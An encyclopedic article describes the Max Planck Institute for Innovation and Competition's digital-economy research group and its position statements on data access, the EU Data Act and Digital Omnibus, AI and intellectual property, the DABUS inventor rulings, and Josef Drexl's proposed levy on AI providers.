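# The Regulation of the Digital Economy research group at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition

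## The research group and how it writes position statements

The Regulation of the Digital Economy research group is a team of legal scholars at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. Its members study who should control the data that digital products generate, how intellectual property law should treat artificial intelligence (AI), and how competition law should deal with large technology companies. They write books and journal articles, and they also write position statements, which are signed papers that the institute issues in its own name to comment on a law, proposal, consultation or court ruling.

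The institute belongs to the Max Planck Society, a German organisation for basic research. It opened in 1966 as an institute for patent, copyright and competition law. It added an economics department in 2013 and took its present name in 2014, as it recounts in *The Institute*. In its profile of the institute, the Max Planck Society promises guidance "on an impartial basis", but the scholars' conclusions can still favour one side of a debate. In one statement they recommend abolishing an existing EU right.

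### The group and its people

The group's first subject was data. In statements of August 2016 and April 2017, its members rejected the idea that the law should assign data to an owner. On its project page, *Regulation of the Digital Economy*, the institute says this left open when the law should give others access to data and how it can do so without hurting innovation and competition. The group's second subject was AI and intellectual property. The institute presents its work on platforms separately, under *Competition Law, Regulation and Data Protection in the Digital Economy*, though some of the same people work on both.

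Two directors of the institute, Josef Drexl and Reto Hilty, led the AI work together. The institute named them as leaders of the group when it announced the April 2021 statement, and as leaders of the AI project in its notice on the group's technical paper. Both became directors in 2002. Hilty, who studied mechanical engineering before turning to patent and licensing law, retired at the end of January 2024 and is now an emeritus director, according to the institute's notice *Reto M. Hilty Retires* (2024).

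The institute's profiles of Josef Drexl, Heiko Richter and Daria Kim and its *Activity Report 2021–2023* indicate who works on what. Drexl works on competition law and intellectual property, especially copyright, and has written at length on access rights for users of connected devices. Richter specialises in data regulation, and his dissertation is on public-sector information as a kind of infrastructure. Kim, whose doctorate was on access to clinical trial data, works on patents, drug innovation and AI. Begoña González Otero studies AI, data standards and interoperability, and Klaus Wiedemann studies the overlap between competition law and data protection. Valentina Moscon works on copyright, including how copyright and technical locks obstruct the training of AI systems. Jörg Hoffmann, whose ProMarket profile mentions earlier work for law firms and the European Commission, covers competition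 and data law. Peter Slowinski's dissertation is on the harmful side effects of enforcing intellectual property rights.

The group's name seems to have dropped out of use after 2021, though the work continues under Josef Drexl with changing co-authors. The institute last updated the project page in December 2019, when it listed fifteen members, not including the two directors. Some of the fifteen have since moved to other universities or into legal practice. In its activity report for 2021 to 2023, the institute divided the same work among separate projects on AI, data access and digital competition, none of which carries the group's name. It still credited "a research group" with the Data Act statement of 2022. By 2026, its list of *Opinions* referred to "Josef Drexl's team", meaning Drexl, Kateryna Militsyna and Gil Dagan. Militsyna and Dagan were not members in 2019.

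### What the statements are about, and when they can matter

Much of the group's writing depends on the distinction between exclusive rights and data access rights. An exclusive right, such as a copyright or a patent, lets its holder stop others from using something. A data access right lets its holder obtain and use data that someone else controls, without owning it. For example, if a tractor records soil conditions, a manufacturer with an exclusive right in the readings could sue a rival that used them without permission. A farmer with an access right could demand the readings, and perhaps pass them to a repair shop, while the manufacturer went on using them.

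Competition law is another tool. It forbids abuse of a dominant position and agreements that restrict competition, and it lets authorities review mergers. Under these rules a company may have to share its data, but usually only after an authority or a court has examined the market and the company's power in it. This process is slow, which is one reason the group has also looked at access rules that would apply without such an examination.

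Outsiders can enter EU law-making at several points. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, often begins with a public consultation, when the basic idea is still open. The group's 2017 statement on data responded to one of these consultations. Once the Commission has published a proposal, the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments can amend it, and commentators can argue over individual articles, as the institute did with the Data Act in 2022. Outsiders can also comment on how a law should be implemented after it is adopted. Drexl, Conde Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Position Statement of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, commented on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms, on 2 May 2023, the day the act began to apply. The text was fixed by then, but it was still open how the Commission and the courts would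 read and enforce it.

### From a workshop to a statement

The group took nearly two years to prepare its April 2021 statement on AI. The members wanted to understand the technology before commenting on the law, so they read technical literature, interviewed practitioners and, on 11 June 2019, held a workshop with AI researchers.

In October 2019 they published what they had learned in *Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (Drexl, Hilty et al., 2019). The paper explains the basics of AI, especially machine learning, in fifteen pages of questions and answers. Its fourteen authors observed that lawyers were discussing machine learning intensely while many technical points remained ambiguous and caused confusion. They presented the paper as background for the group's legal research.

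The first occasion to use it came within months. On 13 December 2019 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright and related rights, published a draft list of policy issues raised by AI and invited comments. Drexl, Hilty and colleagues (2020) replied on 11 February 2020 with *Comments of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, which makes thirty numbered points in nine pages. Much of the document discusses whether WIPO had asked the right questions.

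WIPO's draft took it as fairly clear that AI could generate inventions autonomously. The group asked for support for that premise, and pointed out that a WIPO background document of May 2019 had treated the same possibility as science fiction. It then proposed to separate three things that the draft ran together:

- AI-generated inventions, which a system produces without human intervention;
- AI-assisted inventions, for which a person uses AI as a tool;
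- AI-implemented inventions, in which AI is part of the invention itself.

A debate about "AI inventions" in general would miss a legal difference between inventions made with the help of AI and inventions that include it. A patent applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Drexl and colleagues argued that for an AI-assisted invention, it does not matter which tools the inventor used, and that patent law has never required applicants to explain how an invention came about. If AI is part of the invention, however, the applicant may struggle to describe it adequately.

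Some of the group's other comments draw directly on the technical paper. The group observed that WIPO's many references to training data suggested it was thinking mainly of machine learning, yet evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, need no training data. WIPO had mentioned trade secrets only once, in passing. The group replied that the subject belonged on the list because outsiders find it difficult to reconstruct how a machine-learning component works, which gives companies a stronger incentive to rely on secrecy. It also restated its older view on data, opposing new exclusive rights but welcoming discussion of access rights in particular sectors.

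The same twelve people signed the statement of 9 April 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law* (Drexl, Hilty and colleagues, 2021). It went beyond WIPO's questions and covered every stage of AI development, from training data through algorithms and models to the output. They considered only EU law on copyright, patents, designs, databases and trade secrets, and credited the 2019 workshop for their technical understanding.

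The institute sometimes has less time to write a statement. It published its *Position Statement of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition* (2025) on technology licensing twelve weeks after the Commission's call for contributions.

### Twenty-six graded propositions

After a short introduction, the April 2021 statement lists 26 numbered propositions, and the rest of the paper explains them one by one. The authors grouped the propositions under three headings by how firmly they were prepared to assert them.

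| Subject | "It can be stated" | "It is likely" | Research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as input for AI | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| AI algorithms and models | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Output made with or by AI | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 4 |

For example, the authors write that it "can be stated" that a new protection right for AI-generated output is not justified on present knowledge. They consider it "likely" that neither machine-learning models nor algorithms count as computer programs under the EU's Software Directive. They also write that research must show whether the law should provide for compulsory licences, which oblige a rightholder to let others use a protected technology for payment, where AI serves as a basic research tool.

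The sorting is useful to legislators because it shows which points the group would act on now and which it considers premature. For the four open questions, the group also says what it does not yet know. For instance, it did not know whether licence terms that forbid combining one dataset with another hold back machine learning in practice. It therefore suggested studying how companies license data, and considering a ban on such terms only if the problem turned out to be real.

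The top grade needs more careful reading. Drexl and colleagues argued that those who want a new right for AI output must justify it, and found that nobody had. This is a weaker claim than saying that such a right would do harm, and new evidence could overturn it.

The paper also gives no criteria for the grades, and describes its propositions only as "more or less robust insights". The grade "it can be stated" covers a reading of existing law (collections of training data rarely qualify for copyright protection as databases), a prediction (pooling data can make licensing easier) and a recommendation (the EU should adjust or, better, abolish its special database right). A lawyer can check the reading against statutes and judgments, but the case for abolition depends on economic effects and how one weighs them, so the grade cannot mean the same kind of certainty for both.

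Some explanations are less certain than the claims they support. The authors state without qualification that training AI on protected works can violate the right of integrity, an author's right to object to distortions of a work, but they end their explanation by leaving the matter to further discussion. They also state that trade secrets, contracts and similar means protect algorithms and models sufficiently, but explain only that these means "appear to be generally working efficiently" and give no market evidence.

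The paper also records no disagreement. Two directors, three senior research fellows and seven doctoral students all signed the whole text. They may have agreed on everything, but a reader cannot tell whether "likely" reflects thin evidence or a divided group, or whether anyone objected to abolishing the database right. Junior researchers may hesitate to disagree in print with their own institute's directors. A sentence on how the group settled the grades would have helped.

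Some of the grades are also more dated than others. Two of the propositions, on inventors and on designers, concern only "the current use of AI as a tool" as of spring 2021, before generative AI came into wide use. The institute returned to copyright and AI in 2026, but its list of opinions up to August of that year does not include a regraded version of the 26 propositions.

### The main statements

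The table below lists the main statements since 2017. The occasions come mostly from the institute's list, and the lengths, where known, come from the Max Planck Society's list of opinions and journal records.

| Date | Occasion | Addressee | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2017 | Consultation on the European data economy | European Commission | 13 pages |
| 11 February 2020 | Draft issues paper on AI and intellectual property | WIPO | 9 pages |
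| 9 April 2021 | General debate on AI and intellectual property | Policymakers, no single body | 26 pages |
| 7 September 2021 | Court rulings on AI systems as inventors | Courts and legislators, no single body | 11 pages |
| 2022 (announced 14 June) | Proposal for the Data Act | EU legislature | – |
| 2 May 2023 | Implementation of the Digital Markets Act | Mainly the European Commission | 12 journal pages |
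| 6 February 2024 | Proposal on standard essential patents | EU legislature | – |
| 25 April 2025 | Review of competition rules for technology licensing | European Commission | 15 journal pages |
| 25 June 2026 | Consultation on copyright and generative AI | European Commission | – |

The 2024 statement is about standard essential patents, which cover technology that a manufacturer must use to comply with a technical standard. The institute issued the last three statements, but not under the old group's name. It has also issued statements outside the group's field, on design law, plant breeding and the compulsory licensing of patents.

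Only position statements carry the institute's authority, but they appear in the same series as personal papers, so readers have to check the title page to tell them apart. *EU Copyright Reform* (Drexl, 2026), published on 12 May 2026 as research paper 26-06, presents Drexl's own views on generative AI and authors' livelihoods. Six weeks later, Drexl, Militsyna and Dagan signed the institute's position statement on the same subject, published as number 26-10. Members also write commissioned studies, such as Drexl's 2018 report on connected devices for the European consumer organisation BEUC, and these carry only their authors' authority.

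## Data access and the EU Data Act

### The data producer's right

In January 2017 the European Commission suggested that the EU might create a data producer's right, an ownership-like right in the non-personal data that machines generate. Under this proposal, the owner or long-term user of a device, such as a farmer who leases a tractor, could use the data and decide who else could use it. In practice the manufacturer usually controls the data a tractor generates, and the Commission hoped that giving users their own right would make more of this data available to others.

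The group had already argued against data ownership in the institute's *Position Statement "Data Ownership and Access to Data"* (2016). In its reply to the Commission, dated 26 April 2017, it questioned whether there was any market failure for the new right to correct. Lawmakers usually justify exclusive rights on the grounds that too few people will pay to develop a drug or a film if anyone can copy it cheaply. The group saw no comparable shortage of machine data. A tractor needs engine temperature readings to run, so its manufacturer would install the sensors even without a property right. Companies can also keep data from rivals by technical means, and they already sell it under contract.

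A new exclusive right could also make data harder to use. A company that wanted to combine readings from thousands of machines would need permission from every rights holder, and it might be hard to tell who the holders were. With a tractor, for example, the owner, the contractor who drives it and the maker of the sensor all contribute to the data. A manufacturer with enough bargaining power could also have buyers sign the right over to it, which would give it legal control of data it had already controlled in practice.

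The group thought the main problem was that people could not get existing data they needed. An access right addresses this directly. At that stage the group favoured access rules for particular sectors, where lawmakers could see who needed which data and why.

The Commission never proposed the data producer's right. On 23 February 2022 it proposed the Data Act, which instead gives users a right to obtain the data from their connected devices and share it with others. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the act in December 2023 as Regulation 2023/2854, and most of it has applied since 12 September 2025.

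### A farmer, a manufacturer and a repair firm

Under the adopted text of the Data Act on EUR-Lex, a farmer who wants a tractor's engine data to go to an independent repair firm, for example, must ask the manufacturer or let the repair firm ask on the farmer's behalf. The repair firm has no right of its own to the data. The manufacturer must then supply the data it has readily available, in the same quality that it has itself and, where feasible, in real time, along with the metadata the repair firm needs to interpret it. Most small manufacturers are exempt.

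Access is "free of charge to the user" in that the farmer pays the manufacturer nothing, but the repair firm may have to pay, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If the firm is part of a large chain, the price can include a margin and reflect what the manufacturer invested in collecting the data. An independent small or medium-sized firm pays no more than the cost of making the data available, such as formatting and transmission. The manufacturer must disclose how it calculated the price. The repair firm can still add the cost to the farmer's bill.

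The manufacturer's main ground for refusing to share data is trade secrecy. It must identify which data are trade secrets, but it only has to disclose them as far as the repair strictly requires. It can then ask the repair firm to agree to safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access protocols. If they cannot agree, or the firm breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the secret data. It may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, where it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards. In either case it must give written reasons and notify the national authority.

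The repair firm can challenge the decision before that authority or in court. If the manufacturer agrees, the two can also go to a certified dispute settlement body. The body has 90 days to decide, which is a long wait for a farmer whose tractor breaks down at harvest time. If the manufacturer loses, it pays the body's fees. The decision is binding only if both parties agreed to this beforehand.

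The repair firm may use the data only for the purposes it agreed with the farmer, and must normally delete it afterwards. It may not use the data to develop a competing tractor or to work out the manufacturer's production methods. It may not pass the data to a gatekeeper, a large platform company with special duties under the Digital Markets Act, and may pass it to anyone else only under a contract with the farmer. These limits do not stop the firm from competing with the manufacturer's own workshops.

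Some of these limits are contentious. *The Data Act Proposal* (Hennemann, Ebner and Karsten, 2023) reviews the literature and reports doubts about whether excluding gatekeepers helps innovation and whether users would bother to request data. The second doubt matters more because the mechanism depends on users' requests, so repair firms, for example, get no data unless farmers ask.

### What the group wanted changed

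Nine members of the institute, including Drexl, signed the 124-page statement of 25 May 2022, which comments on every part of the proposed Data Act and recommends amendments. They welcomed the initiative but thought several provisions would let other rights undercut the new data access right. Three of them summarised these points in a Wolters Kluwer blog post, *A Closer Insight into Copyright related Issues in the Position Statement*.

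One such right is the EU's database right, which protects substantial investment in a database. Because a manufacturer could have invoked it to withhold device data, the Commission proposed that it should not apply to databases containing data from connected devices. The group agreed that the database right had to give way where it conflicted with the user's access right, but thought the drafting could be improved. Under the redrafted clause, Article 43 of the adopted act, the database right does not apply when data come from a connected product within the act's scope, "in particular" in relation to users' rights to access and share data. This ties the exception more closely to its purpose, as the group wanted. Estelle Derclaye and Martin Husovec also suggested improvements to the proposed clause, which they called counterproductive, in a March 2022 paper listed in the review by Hennemann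 and colleagues.

Copyright raised a similar conflict, for which the Commission had proposed no solution. The group pointed out that the proposal defined "data" to include compilations and audiovisual recordings. A user's request could therefore cover a database protected by copyright, or photographs taken automatically from a plane or satellite, which related rights may protect. The adopted act keeps the broad definition and adds only that copyright law remains unaffected, so it does not settle whether the user's right of access or copyright prevails when the two conflict.

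The proposal let data holders use technical measures to prevent unauthorised access. Drexl and colleagues found this acceptable in general, but asked lawmakers to clarify that data holders must not use such measures to make the data they hand over incompatible with other systems. The adopted Article 11 meets this request in part at most. It forbids measures that hinder users from obtaining, using or sharing their data, but does not mention interoperability.

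The group also recommended that the act anticipate problems with patents and copyright in application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which one program obtains data from another. The Commission wanted operators of shared European "data spaces" to describe their APIs well enough for others to use them, but the group warned that these rights could prevent such use. It added that later intellectual property legislation could narrow or exclude this protection. The corresponding article of the adopted act still requires a description of the APIs but has no provision on intellectual property rights in them.

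Lawmakers strengthened trade secret protection for data holders during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal already made disclosure conditional on confidentiality measures, and lawmakers added the manufacturer's rights to withhold data and, exceptionally, to refuse a request. Industry had lobbied for stronger protection. DOT Europe (2022), an association of technology companies, called in May 2022 for "more robust safeguards for trade secrets and intellectual property" so as not to discourage investment in generating data. The argument has some force, because a manufacturer that must share the results of costly engineering may collect less data or design its products to store less of it. But the adopted refusal right is narrowly worded, and how much it weakens the user's right depends on how strictly authorities examine claims of serious damage.

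The act also lets public bodies demand data from companies without going through a user if they can show an exceptional need, such as a flood or an epidemic. Hennemann and colleagues thought the proposed grounds were too broad and unspecific to justify handing over personal data. The adopted text addresses much of this objection. Outside emergencies, public bodies may request only non-personal data, and small firms need not supply it.

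Heiko Richter, one of the nine authors, has studied the flow of data in the opposite direction, from public bodies to outside users. His comparison of public-sector information with infrastructure suggests a case for openness. Much of a road's value comes from journeys its builders did not plan, and the same reasoning favours opening public data to many users without asking each of them for a particular purpose. The Data Act treats company data differently. A public body must have a specific need, and a repair firm must have a user's request and an agreed purpose. Companies have investments and secrets to protect, which partly explains the difference, but these conditions make it hard to accommodate uses nobody has thought of yet.

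### How much credit the institute can claim

In *Data Access Rights and the EU Data Act*, the institute says it "successfully opposed" the data producer's right and then concentrated on access rights, including one for users of connected devices. It suggests that the act could therefore be considered "the fruit of the Institute's endeavors".

The 2016 statement came before the Commission floated a data producer's right, which it later dropped. Drexl's BEUC study appeared four years before the Commission proposed an access right for users of connected devices. This timing is consistent with the group having influenced the Commission, but it shows only that the group argued early for what eventually happened. ALLEA, the European federation of science academies, also opposed the data producer's right in *Refrain from Creating New IP Rights for Machine-Generated Data*, on the ground that astronomy,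 biology, geology and other sciences depend on such data. A Commission document crediting the institute's arguments would be better evidence of influence, but the institute cites none.

Scholars also disagree about how completely the idea of data ownership has been abandoned. The adopted act allows a manufacturer to use non-personal device data only under a contract with the user. Previously, as Hennemann and colleagues explain, anyone who had such data could generally use it freely, subject to trade secret law. They read the new requirement as attributing the data to the user, though without creating a full property right. Other scholars whom they review go further and speak of co-ownership between user and manufacturer. The contract requirement therefore revives part of the 2017 idea, but it binds only the data holder, whereas an ownership right would bind everyone, including a company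 that obtained the data independently. The institute can fairly say that the right the Commission floated did not become law.

Wolfgang Kerber, an economist at the University of Marburg, is much less satisfied with the result. Kerber (2022), in *Data Act*, called the proposal a huge "win" for the companies that already held device data. Manufacturers gain exclusive control of the data through the technical design of their products, and it had been unclear whether the law regarded this control as legitimate. In Kerber's reading, the Commission had now accepted it and given other companies no direct right to the data. An article by Eckardt and Kerber argues on economic grounds that this control amounts to a "property-like position", which leaves others too little data and harms innovation, competition and choice. The 2022 statement was more guarded about how complete manufacturers' control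 is.

Kerber and the group are closer than these verdicts suggest, since both want more data access without data ownership. *Governance of IoT data* (Kerber, 2022), a later presentation, predicts in its subtitle that the act will not fulfil its objectives. The institute calls its own evaluation "rather mixed" and fears that the promised benefits will not materialise. The two differ in what they compare the act with. The group considers it a success compared with the 2017 proposal, while Kerber compares it with a law that would give repair firms and innovators access in their own right, and by that standard it mostly leaves the manufacturer in charge until a user intervenes.

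There is stronger evidence that the group contributed to the general direction of EU data law than that it affected the wording. On the requests described above, lawmakers redrafted the database clause, partly addressed technical locks, and did not resolve the problems with copyright and APIs.

### AI training data and the Digital Omnibus

The institute's broadest complaint is that the act does too little about access to data for developing AI, which the institute considers the most important question in the debate. In the 2022 statement, Drexl and colleagues distinguished innovation that adds value to a product the user already owns, such as a repair service, from innovation unrelated to the product, such as a model that predicts crop yields. The user's right suits the first kind well. The second kind needs data from a great many machines, and the act gives companies no right to such aggregated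 data. A company would have to persuade thousands of farmers to make requests, and might have to pay each manufacturer for the data.

The adopted act may even make pooled data harder to buy. A manufacturer may pass non-personal data on to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user, so a willing seller first needs suitable contracts with its customers. A right to aggregated data would avoid these obstacles but would be far more intrusive, because engine readings from all of a manufacturer's machines could reveal a great deal about its business that one farmer's readings do not. Objections about trade secrets would therefore be stronger.

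The next changes to the act may reduce access. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it would merge three other data laws into the Data Act, including the Open Data Directive, which governs the reuse of the public-sector information that Richter studied. It would also let a data holder refuse a request by showing a high risk that entities from countries with weaker legal protection would unlawfully obtain or use the data, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*. This covers EU companies that such entities control, so a tractor manufacturer might refuse a repair firm's request because of who owns the firm.

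Germany, France, Italy, Spain and other member states pressed for stronger protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In its *Guidance for further work* (2026), the Council of the EU recalled that the 2023 act had struck a "delicate balance" between trade secrets and the supply of data for AI, research and innovation, and asked the member states whether to keep that balance. Czechia replied, in comments published by the Council, that a later draft upset it by making the exemptions widely applicable.

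By the summer of 2026, the Council's compromise text had loosened the refusal test considerably. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* compares it with the law in force:

| Issue | Data Act in force | Council compromise, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a company may refuse because of economic damage | Only in exceptional circumstances | No such restriction |
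| How probable serious damage must be | "Highly likely" | "Likely" |
| Risk from entities in countries with weaker protection | No separate ground for refusal | Separate ground for refusal |
| Requests by public bodies | Emergencies, and other tasks with an exceptional need | Almost only emergencies and recovery from them |

The change from "highly likely" to "likely" could matter more to the farmer than the new ground about foreign entities, since it would apply to every repair firm. Statistical offices would also no longer be able to request company data for routine statistics.

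The Omnibus would make AI training easier in another way. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states want to let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object. This affects what a company may do with data it can already obtain, but it does not oblige a manufacturer to share anything, so it does not answer the institute's complaint.

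The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. In June, the responsible committees of the European Parliament had published a joint draft report which, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), includes additional provisions on oversight of the Data Act. Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions begin negotiating the final text with the Commission.

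## AI and intellectual property

A company that trains an AI system copies material that others may own. It may want to keep the resulting model to itself, and someone may want to claim rights in the text, images or designs the system produces. In its April 2021 statement, the group wanted to make training material easier to use, saw no need for new rights in models, and opposed new rights in AI output.

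### Training material

EU copyright law allows copying without permission only under a closed list of exceptions. Two of them, both from a 2019 directive, cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. The other lets anyone mine works they have lawful access to, unless the rightholder has opted out.

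Drexl and colleagues found these exceptions too inflexible for AI development because their conditions and scope were uncertain. They thought the EU could not realistically solve this by adopting American-style fair use, which lets courts decide case by case whether copying is fair, and the EU Court of Justice had ruled in 2019 that fundamental rights do not justify copying beyond the listed exceptions. A company that supplies documents under a contract restricting their use might also invoke trade secret law against mining that copyright law permits.

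The EU's AI Act of 2024 removed some of the uncertainty by confirming that the opt-out system applies to AI training. It also requires developers who sell in the EU to respect opt-outs even if they train elsewhere. Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, explains this in a chapter of *Navigating the (Legal) Challenges of the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026). But the exception is no more flexible than before, because a developer still needs a licence for every work whose owner has opted out.

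The group also wanted to limit injunctions, which are court orders to stop an infringement. European courts normally grant one when they find that someone has infringed an intellectual property right. A developer might then have to withdraw a model built from thousands of datasets because of a dispute over one of them, and it is often unclear whether any right protects that dataset. Drexl and colleagues preferred the approach of the US Supreme Court in *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), under which courts do not automatically grant an injunction for an infringement. If protected material is indispensable to later innovation, its owner would be entitled to money but could not always stop the use.

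This test suits some AI systems better than others. A hospital's scans of a rare disease may have no substitute, but training a language model requires many books and no particular novel. A novelist could therefore still obtain an injunction unless the court considered the books together.

### Models

The group saw no need for new rights in AI models because companies can protect their investment in other ways, which is much the same reason it had opposed data ownership. A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers set during training) on its own servers, bind customers by contract, and sue anyone who obtains the weights dishonestly.

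A developer can also patent a specific technical use of a model, but not the algorithm or the model as such. Drexl and colleagues wanted patent offices to apply this limit properly so that the basic methods stay free for everyone to use. They argued that applicants can describe neural networks adequately, rejecting the common view that the networks are "black boxes". A skilled person can reproduce a network without knowing why it gives a particular answer. A detailed account of the training process, including the algorithm and how the developer selected the data, is usually enough.

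The group also warned against too much protection. Under EU trade secret law, a model trained on stolen data may count as an infringing product, which its developer would be barred from selling. The group thought that treating models this way would probably do more harm than good, since selling a model does not necessarily reveal the data, and noted that Japanese government guidelines rule it out. However, the group's conclusion on models leaves out a drawback of relying on secrecy. Other developers learn very little from a model that is kept secret, whereas a patent holder must publish the invention.

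### Output and the database right

Copyright protects human creativity, so it does not cover material that an AI system generates by itself. If a person uses AI as a tool, protection depends on how much that person contributed. Some have proposed a new right to protect the material that copyright does not cover. Legislators usually grant such rights to reward a creator or correct a market failure. Drexl and colleagues replied that without a human creator there is nobody to reward, and that nobody had shown a market failure.

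The economic part of this argument has become stronger since 2021. In the abstract of the July 2026 journal version of *EU Copyright Reform*, Drexl describes an abundance of high-quality AI content, produced so cheaply that it threatens the livelihoods of many creative professionals.

The group also wanted to curtail the EU's existing database right, which lasts 15 years but can start a new term when a database changes substantially. An AI system that constantly adds inferred data could therefore renew the protection of its database indefinitely. The group considered requiring owners to register the right and prove that a database had changed enough to justify a new term, but preferred to abolish the right altogether. The Data Act later removed the right only for data from connected products.

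Abolishing the database right has a drawback by the group's own reasoning. In its discussion of data pools, the group argued that companies will invest in good data only if they can recover more than the cost of copying it. Without the right, a company that paid people to label a million images would have to rely on contracts and secrecy to recover the expense, and might share the images with fewer people.

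### DABUS and the human inventor

On 30 July 2021 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that an AI system could be an inventor under Australian patent law. The case concerned DABUS, a system of neural networks whose owner, Stephen Thaler, had named it as the inventor in patent applications around the world. Judge Jonathan Beach reasoned that "inventor", like "dishwasher", is an agent noun that can refer to a person or a machine, that machines were already producing patentable results, and that nothing in the Patents Act excluded machines as inventors.

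Kim, Drexl and colleagues replied to Beach in *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* on 7 September 2021. They pointed out that a word like "dishwasher" describes a tool, and nobody gives research tools the rights of an inventor. Beach had relied on legal scholarship for the technical facts and had cited no verified example of an invention without a human inventor. A European Commission report he cited was even written on the assumption that fully autonomous invention did not exist.

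For technical detail, they relied on *Ten Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence That Can Mislead Patent Law Analysis*, a 2021 paper that Kim had written with machine-learning researchers and that led to a journal article in 2022. The researchers described current AI systems as optimisation techniques that people must set up for each problem. The April statement lists the human decisions involved: putting the problem in a form that a computer can solve, selecting the data, defining a good result, choosing or adapting the algorithm, and interpreting the outcome.

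Five judges of the Full Federal Court overturned the Australian ruling in April 2022, holding that the inventor must be a natural person. Later that year, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

The factual claim that people make the decisive choices weakens as AI systems take over more of the decisions on the group's list. Someone who only sets the task, for example by naming a target in the body and asking for a protein that binds to it, may have done too little to count as an inventor. Kim and colleagues quote a study for the European Patent Office which found that inventors must contribute more than abstract ideas. The April statement left open how far AI might develop.

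The legal argument against AI inventors is that an inventor acquires rights, including in many countries the right to the patent, and an AI system cannot hold rights. This argument applies regardless of who makes the technical choices. Kim and colleagues thought that patent law alone should not give AI systems legal capacity, because legal capacity matters throughout the legal system. They also argued that legislators must first decide whether inventions made without human input should receive patents. Patents raise prices, which is justified only if they produce benefits that would not otherwise occur, and an AI system does not respond to incentives as people do.

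If an AI system does most of the inventive work and the law recognises only human inventors, a company has good reason to exaggerate what its employees contributed. Patent offices may also have to raise the standard for inventiveness, because a patentable invention must not be obvious to a skilled person, and more inventions become obvious once every skilled person has a capable AI system. Drexl and colleagues thought in 2021 that routine use of neural networks might make it difficult to assess whether an invention is obvious.

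### Drexl's levy

The 2021 statement focused mainly on giving AI developers access to protected works. Drexl's later proposals, made in his own name, pay more attention to authors. In November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. GEMA is a German collecting society, which collects payments for the use of music and distributes them to authors and other rightholders. The court held that a model infringes copyright if it stores song lyrics in a way that lets users reproduce them through prompts.

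Drexl thinks the ruling misses the main problem, according to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*. Models reproduce stored works in relatively few cases, and developers try to prevent it. Far more often, AI produces something new that serves the same purpose. When a newspaper publishes an AI article instead of commissioning one, a journalist loses work even though no one's sentences were copied. Copyright has always allowed this kind of competition between different works.

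At a symposium in Munich on 14 November 2025, Drexl compared four ways of paying authors (*KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, 2025). An extended collective licence is a licence from a collecting society that also covers rightholders who are not its members.

| Option | Favours authors over other rightholders? | Applies wherever the AI was trained? | Further difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended collective licences | No | Not assured | – |
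| Copyright exception for AI development, with payment for that use | Yes | Not assured | – |
| Copyright exception for AI development, with payment when a company distributes an AI system | Yes | Yes | Payment does not properly compensate for the free use of works |
| Separate levy on AI companies, with a copyright exception | Yes | Yes | EU law on copyright and collecting societies must change |

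Drexl prefers the levy. Commercial providers and operators of AI systems would pay a share of their revenue for making AI output available in a country, whether or not the output copied anything. Authors would not have to show that anyone had used their works. Only they would benefit, and not publishers, partly because publishers increasingly use AI themselves at authors' expense. The copyright exception would apply at least where AI output does not reproduce a work. The proposal continues the idea behind the 2021 recommendation on injunctions, since developers could use the works and authors would receive money instead of the right to block that use.

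Collecting societies would distribute the levy as a supplement to their ordinary payments. For example, if a society had €2 million from the levy and €10 million in ordinary payments to make, each payment would rise by 20%, so an author due €500 would receive another €100.

The published descriptions differ on how long this supplement would last. Drexl gave the example of increasing payouts during the five years after publication, which would favour recent work. The Max Planck Society describes a surcharge on other distributions over the last five years, which could also benefit an author who lives on the royalties from one old bestseller.

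Under either version, the supplement would give less help to the authors who lose most to AI. If displacement by AI cuts an author's ordinary payouts from €500 to €250, the supplement in the example falls from €100 to €50. Counting several past years would delay this effect. Drexl would also let collecting societies spend part of the money on training for authors.

For journalism, Drexl suggests an additional household charge modelled on the German broadcasting fee. Voters would decide each year which press publishers received the money. To qualify, a publisher would have to meet quality standards and devote a minimum share of its spending to journalists' pay, which would give it a reason not to replace them with AI. This could support investigative reporting that advertisers and subscribers do not fund, but popular newspapers might still attract most of the votes.

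### Objections to the levy

One objection is that payment duties would hold back AI in Europe. In its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), the American technology think tank ITIF says mandatory compensation would restrict access to training data. Drexl's levy largely avoids this problem because it comes with a copyright exception and does not charge for training. It would also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, has called for a similar revenue-based levy that includes foreign providers, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Drexl's levy would still raise costs for European businesses that operate AI systems commercially, by an amount that depends on the rate, which he did not specify.

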